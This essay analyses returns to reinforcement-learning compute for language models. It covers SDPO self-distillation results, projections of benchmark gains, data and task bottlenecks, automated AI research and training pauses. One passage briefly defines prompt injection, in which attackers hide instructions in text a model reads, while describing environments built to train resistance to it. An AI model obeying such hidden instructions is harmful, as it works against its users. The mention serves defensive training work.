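Many tasks produce feedback that RL normally throws away. A failed program may return an error message with the line number, for example, but the model receives only a zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO that turns such feedback into a score for every token without a stronger teacher:

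1. The model attempts the problem, and the environment returns a message.
2. The same model recalculates the probability of each token in its attempt, this time with the message in its context. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the context can include that solution too.
3. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities.

A token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the feedback and its probability without it. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 80% to 20%, the advantage is −1.39. If the probability stays the same, the advantage is zero. The method generates no extra tokens, so each step takes little more compute than in GRPO.

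On LiveCodeBench, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts. In one chemistry run, SDPO took 50 minutes to match five hours of GRPO. SDPO's lead was greater with larger models, which are better at using feedback in their context. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its token scores into one advantage per rollout, so some of the benefit came from the content of the feedback and not just from scoring each token separately.

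The LiveCodeBench result does not hold for new problems. Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, holding out only half of each problem's test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into separate training and test sets and ran both methods for 200 steps. The table gives the change in score on the unseen problems.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
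| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps for the two Qwen models, although SDPO was ahead at 80 steps, where the original comparison had ended. A saving measured early in training therefore can't be assumed to last. Training on one science with SDPO also lowered the average score in other areas by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

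*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) suggests that SDPO can degrade reasoning by training the student to express less doubt. A model that has the solution in its context rarely writes words such as "wait", so the student learns to write fewer of them and may stop checking its work. SDPO cut one reasoning model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that SDPO training collapsed on two science subjects but stayed stable with a variant that corrected only what followed the error in each attempt.

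Other methods use feedback to produce a better answer and then learn from it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model revise its answer after a critique, then trains it to give the improved answer on its first attempt. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trains a model to revise its own answers and uses the reviser to score each token. Its main phase needs only one rollout per problem instead of a group, though preparing the reviser takes several. Both methods can learn from problems the model always fails on the first attempt, where GRPO gets no signal.

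### Whether denser feedback changes the slope

A method that needs a quarter of the usual compute to reach every score shifts the curve but doesn't change the shallow slope that Ord estimated. The slope would steepen only if the saving grew as training went on, and none of these experiments measured the saving over several tenfold increases in compute.

One good reason to expect the saving to grow is that developers are moving to longer tasks, where a pass-or-fail reward gives less information per token. A million-token attempt with one result gives at most 1 bit. If the same attempt had a separate check every 10,000 tokens, it could give up to 100 bits, and the information per token would stay constant as tasks grew. That could remove some of the loss of slope that longer rollouts cause, though the distillation results suggest that the saving in compute would be much smaller than the gain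 in bits.

The extra feedback would have to come from a source that uses little compute. Finishing an attempt 20 times from intermediate points uses about ten times as many tokens as the attempt itself, because each completion is about half as long on average. This ratio is the same for tasks of any length, so Singh and colleagues' method would use about ten million extra tokens on a million-token project. A learned critic or tests of individual parts of a program would use far less compute, and critics helped most on long tasks in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

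## What continued or diminishing returns would imply for each trajectory

No published curve is detailed enough to show what happens once RL uses more compute than pretraining. Returns could stay log-linear, or they could flatten on each set of tasks and recover when developers add new ones. They could also flatten at a ceiling that only better pretraining can raise, or flatten regardless of what developers do. These possibilities differ in how fast AI would improve, how many fields it would improve in, and who would pay for it.

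### An illustrative projection

As an illustration, suppose a developer's RL compute starts at 1% of its pretraining compute, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 percentage points on a benchmark hard enough that scores stay well below 100%. That slope is roughly what Ord read from OpenAI's charts. Raising RL compute to the level of pretraining compute would take two tenfold increases and add 30 points, while only doubling total training compute. If RL compute grew as fast as it did from o1 to o3, this would take eight months.

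After that, RL can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If the budget grows fivefold a year, slightly faster than the fourfold growth Epoch AI has estimated, RL adds 15 × log₁₀ 5, or about 10.5 points a year. At that rate, the next 30 points take nearly three years and a hundredfold increase in total training compute. The table shows the points gained in each year after RL and pretraining are level.

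| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope stays at 15 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| Slope drops to 7.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| Slope halves after each further tenfold increase | 10.5 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 22.9 |
| A better recipe makes compute three times as effective, once | 17.6 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 38.6 |
| A better recipe does this every year | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 52.9 |

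A single threefold improvement in the recipe adds as much as about eight months of budget growth. To change the pace permanently, developers need to keep finding improvements or find a recipe with a steeper slope. Doubling the slope would give 21 points a year. If the slope instead halves after every tenfold increase, all future RL can add no more than 30 points, most of them in the first three years. The table leaves out any gains from pretraining, which would be growing at the same time.

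The slope also affects whether developers or users pay for improvement. By Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference, users could get the same 10.5 points as a year of RL growth from answers 2.2 times as long. If the slope halves, answers only 1.5 times as long would match that year's gain, so developers would have more reason to let users pay for longer thinking instead of paying for more training themselves.

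### If log-linear returns persist

Scores would rise by the same number of points each year as long as compute budgets kept growing at the same rate. If growth in compute slowed from fivefold to twofold a year, the annual gain would fall from 10.5 points to 4.5 without any change in returns. Energy would eventually be a limit too. Ord calculates that getting one GPT-sized jump from RL alone would take about five years of the world's electricity production.

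Steady gains on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can still mean rapid growth in the length of tasks a model can complete. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold a year, and at half that rate it would still grow 2.6-fold.

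This is why some forecasters expect short timelines even with diminishing returns. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of compute spending, but still gives a median estimate of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Naam reports that the *AI 2027* forecasters say events are following their AI Futures Project scenario more closely than they expected.

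Naam doubts that the rule holds for real work. He calculates that it implies GPT-5.6 Sol should complete tasks of around four hours 80% of the time, and *AI 2027* forecast about 11 hours at the same success rate for July 2026. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the model achieved that rate only for tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ in kind, but a 16- to 44-fold gap is hard to explain by that difference alone.

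Lasting log-linear returns would favour the experience-scaling trajectory, which the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton advocate in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitation cannot take a system beyond existing human knowledge and that high-quality human data is running out, while an agent can keep generating new experience as it improves. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more.

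However, Silver and Sutton describe agents that learn continuously from long streams of interaction with the world. Today's models mostly train on separate tasks and stop learning when training ends. Log-linear returns to current RL would therefore support only part of their argument, and flattening returns would not refute it.

Even with log-linear returns, the human-data cap could hold outside the fields where developers use RL. Naam expects superhuman performance in formal mathematics and parts of programming, where software can generate problems and check answers without waiting for people or the physical world. He does not expect this to produce superhuman judgement everywhere else. Progress would then be fast in a few fields and limited by pretraining in the rest.

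### If new tasks restore the returns

RL would then improve models one field at a time, at a rate that depends on the supply of new tasks. Suppose a benchmark covers ten fields equally, and RL adds 40 points in a field before it flattens. Each field adds 4 points to the average, so gaining 10.5 points a year requires training in two or three new fields a year. If the benchmark covered 100 fields, the same gain would require about 26 new fields a year, unless training in one field also helped in others.

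A model's mathematics scores could level off while the total return to RL stayed high, and this may be happening already. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that RL can reach expert human performance "given the right feedback loop", though in 2025 he thought this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. According to Epoch AI, much of the effort in RL since o1 and o3 has gone into other fields.

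Developers can afford more tasks, but experts are harder to find. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts developers' spending on external data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for AI companies. He told Transformer that he needs skilled attackers for his work on resisting prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads, but there are few to hire. He also said that building environments too quickly will "just produce slop."

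Patel treats the need for these environments as evidence against the experience-scaling trajectory. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that companies build environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, while people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. This work would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, so he infers that the companies expect models to generalise poorly. The supply of expert-written tasks would then limit progress, much as the supply of human-written text did in pretraining.

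A task writer has to supply only a problem and a way to check the answer, so the model can become better than the writer. Even if models can learn on the job, teaching a skill once during training can also make economic sense, because every copy of the model gets it. The developer pays for the environment once, and users don't have to pay for the model to learn the skill again.

Models would have to create their own tasks for capability to keep growing with experience alone. They can already do this in mathematics by writing problems and keeping the ones whose answers pass a check. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects AI systems to find a learning algorithm that transfers between fields, after which they would need few human-made tasks. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told the publication Transformer that the data for many skills does not exist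 yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. He would expect collection to take months and the first attempt to fail even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work.

Slow tasks also limit progress, because more compute doesn't shorten the wait for results. If a task takes three months to produce a result, a developer can run thousands of copies at once but can learn from the results only about four times a year.

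### If only better pretraining raises the ceiling

If RL can add 40 points to a pretrained model and has already added 36, further RL can add at most 4. Progress would then depend on pretraining, and RL would be a finishing stage that developers repeat on each new model. They would have little reason to increase RL's share of compute much beyond the amount needed to bring each model close to its ceiling.

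Gains would probably be broader than in the field-by-field case, because better pretraining helps with many subjects at once. Developers would pay for most of the improvement during training. If the better models were larger, users would also pay more per token, though they might need fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that models' ability to reason within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, appears to be growing exponentially, and that RL does not seem to be the cause.

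This case best fits the human-data-capped trajectory, but only if pretraining itself depends on human data. Developers can also train a new model on earlier models' successful rollouts, as Microsoft did. If this raises the new model's ceiling, capability can still grow with experience, but one model generation at a time. To an outside observer, a model improved this way would look much like one improved with more human text.

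### If returns flatten whatever developers do

If returns diminish, more RL compute would bring little further progress, and developers would have to rely on longer thinking and better methods. This is close to the conclusion of Ord, who argues that inference gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. The compute needed per customer also doesn't fall as the number of customers grows. If a million customers each want 30 times as much thinking, the developer needs about 30 times as much computing capacity to serve them.

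Ord's argument points to longer timelines and an advantage for customers who can pay for more inference. But it is mainly about compute, so better algorithms could still keep capability growing. The cost to users could also fall. In Epoch AI's example, a task that the first capable model completes for $50,000 would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold a year.

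The best available performance might also keep rising if models can use far more inference compute than they did in training. Tillman thinks this probably brings the most impressive capabilities sooner and makes dangerous ones much harder to evaluate. A test with a small inference budget could miss what a model can do with a large one.

Developers can also run many agents in parallel. OpenAI reportedly used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In a follow-up post on parallel agents, Naam points out that the number of agents does not show how much the additional ones contributed. He finds that larger teams solve many separate problems faster, but that their ability to solve harder problems rises only logarithmically or levels off.

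On the human-data-capped trajectory, existing capabilities would keep getting cheaper and reach more users, while new capabilities would depend on research and on how much customers would pay for inference. The experience-scaling trajectory would need a different way of learning, perhaps closer to the one Silver and Sutton describe.

### Whether automated research could offset diminishing returns

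All four cases could change if AI systems became good enough at research to improve recipes, write training tasks and design better learning algorithms. Patel makes a strong argument that they will, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He compares AI research with mathematics, where models make progress through persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas. Because AI research also has results that a program can check, he expects RL to work there too. Automated engineers could then build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. If he is right, a developer could use RL to overcome the shortage of training tasks.

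Naam doubts that such a loop would sustain itself and estimates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger to do so. He cites OpenAI data as evidence of diminishing returns, in which tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship were a power law, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. But researchers use tokens for much besides experiments, and experiments also need computing capacity, so the true return to AI assistance could be much higher.

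He also argues that logarithmic returns to the number of AI researchers cannot sustain a runaway loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. An invented example shows what this does and does not rule out:

- A company has 1,000 AI researchers, who produce 10 units of research a month. Each doubling of their number adds 1 unit a month.
- The first doubling of software efficiency takes 10 units of research, or one month. Every doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers.
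- If each doubling takes 20% more research than the last, progress slows immediately. After ten doublings, the next one takes 3.1 months.
- If each takes only 5% more, progress speeds up at first. After ten doublings, the next one takes 0.81 months, and the time does not rise above one month again until after 27.

The loop eventually slows in both versions, but in the second, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient while progress is still accelerating. Under these assumptions, Naam's argument therefore rules out endless acceleration, but not a long period of it. How long that period lasts depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

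METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If that acceleration compounds, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of major limits from algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae it has no confidence in that conclusion. METR's view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment.

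The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

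Some of the acceleration may come from more compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress is about 1.5 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase both together, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%.

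Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that growing friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Noahpinion describes a similar argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### Observations that would separate the trajectories

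Better benchmark scores are consistent with both trajectories, because developers change pretraining, training recipes and inference along with RL. A model producing a famous mathematical result wouldn't distinguish them either, since both allow superhuman performance where a program can check the answers. The following tests would distinguish them better.

| Test | Human-data-capped | Experience-scaling |
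|---|---|---|
| Give one pretrained model several tenfold increases in RL, with new tasks and fixed answer lengths | Scores flatten despite the new tasks | Scores keep rising |
| Test the model in fields where it had no RL | Little improvement | Clear improvement as RL elsewhere increases |
| Replace expert-written training tasks with tasks that models write | Gains shrink or stop | Gains continue as the models improve |
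| Keep human pretraining data fixed and add models' own verified work | The ceiling after RL barely moves | The ceiling rises with each generation |

One result might not settle the question. A model could keep improving on new tasks in the first test and fail the second, which would mean that RL scales but someone has to supply tasks for every field. Results from all four tests would show whether capability can grow with experience, how broadly it can grow, and whether people have to keep writing the tasks.

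Developers could run these tests, but outsiders would struggle to. To test a model in a field where it had no RL, they would need to know which fields the developer used for RL. They can partly avoid this problem by writing new tests in obscure fields and running them on several generations of models, but better pretraining could also raise those scores.

Spending on RL is weaker evidence. If developers kept increasing RL's share of compute long after it matched pretraining's, they would presumably be seeing better returns than Ord estimated. But they might instead be paying for RL in new fields while returns flattened in old ones. A smaller gap between scores on benchmarks and on OpenAI's internal research tasks would suggest that gains were carrying over to real work, but it would not show whether RL had caused them.

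### Pauses in training

Progress could also slow because developers train less. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused RL training for two weeks on models it planned to deploy and had held its largest planned RL run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards.

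At the projection's rate of 10.5 points a year, a two-week pause in all RL would reduce the gain by about 0.4 points, too little to notice on most benchmarks. A six-month pause would reduce it by 5.2 points, the same as halving the slope for a year. Outsiders usually have only scores by date, and on that chart the six-month pause and the halved slope would look alike. Plotting scores against RL compute would distinguish them, because lower returns would flatten the curve and a pause would leave it unchanged.

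Pausing some environments is harder to detect because it changes the mix of training tasks. If a developer stopped training on cybersecurity and moved the compute to mathematics, the model's cybersecurity scores could level off even when plotted against total RL compute, and the plateau could be mistaken for a ceiling.

Delays in releasing models can also hide progress. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its pause did not stop all training. Amodei called for a slower pace of improvement on 12 September, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If companies respond to such calls by holding back finished models, public benchmarks could show a slowdown while RL continues to improve internal models.
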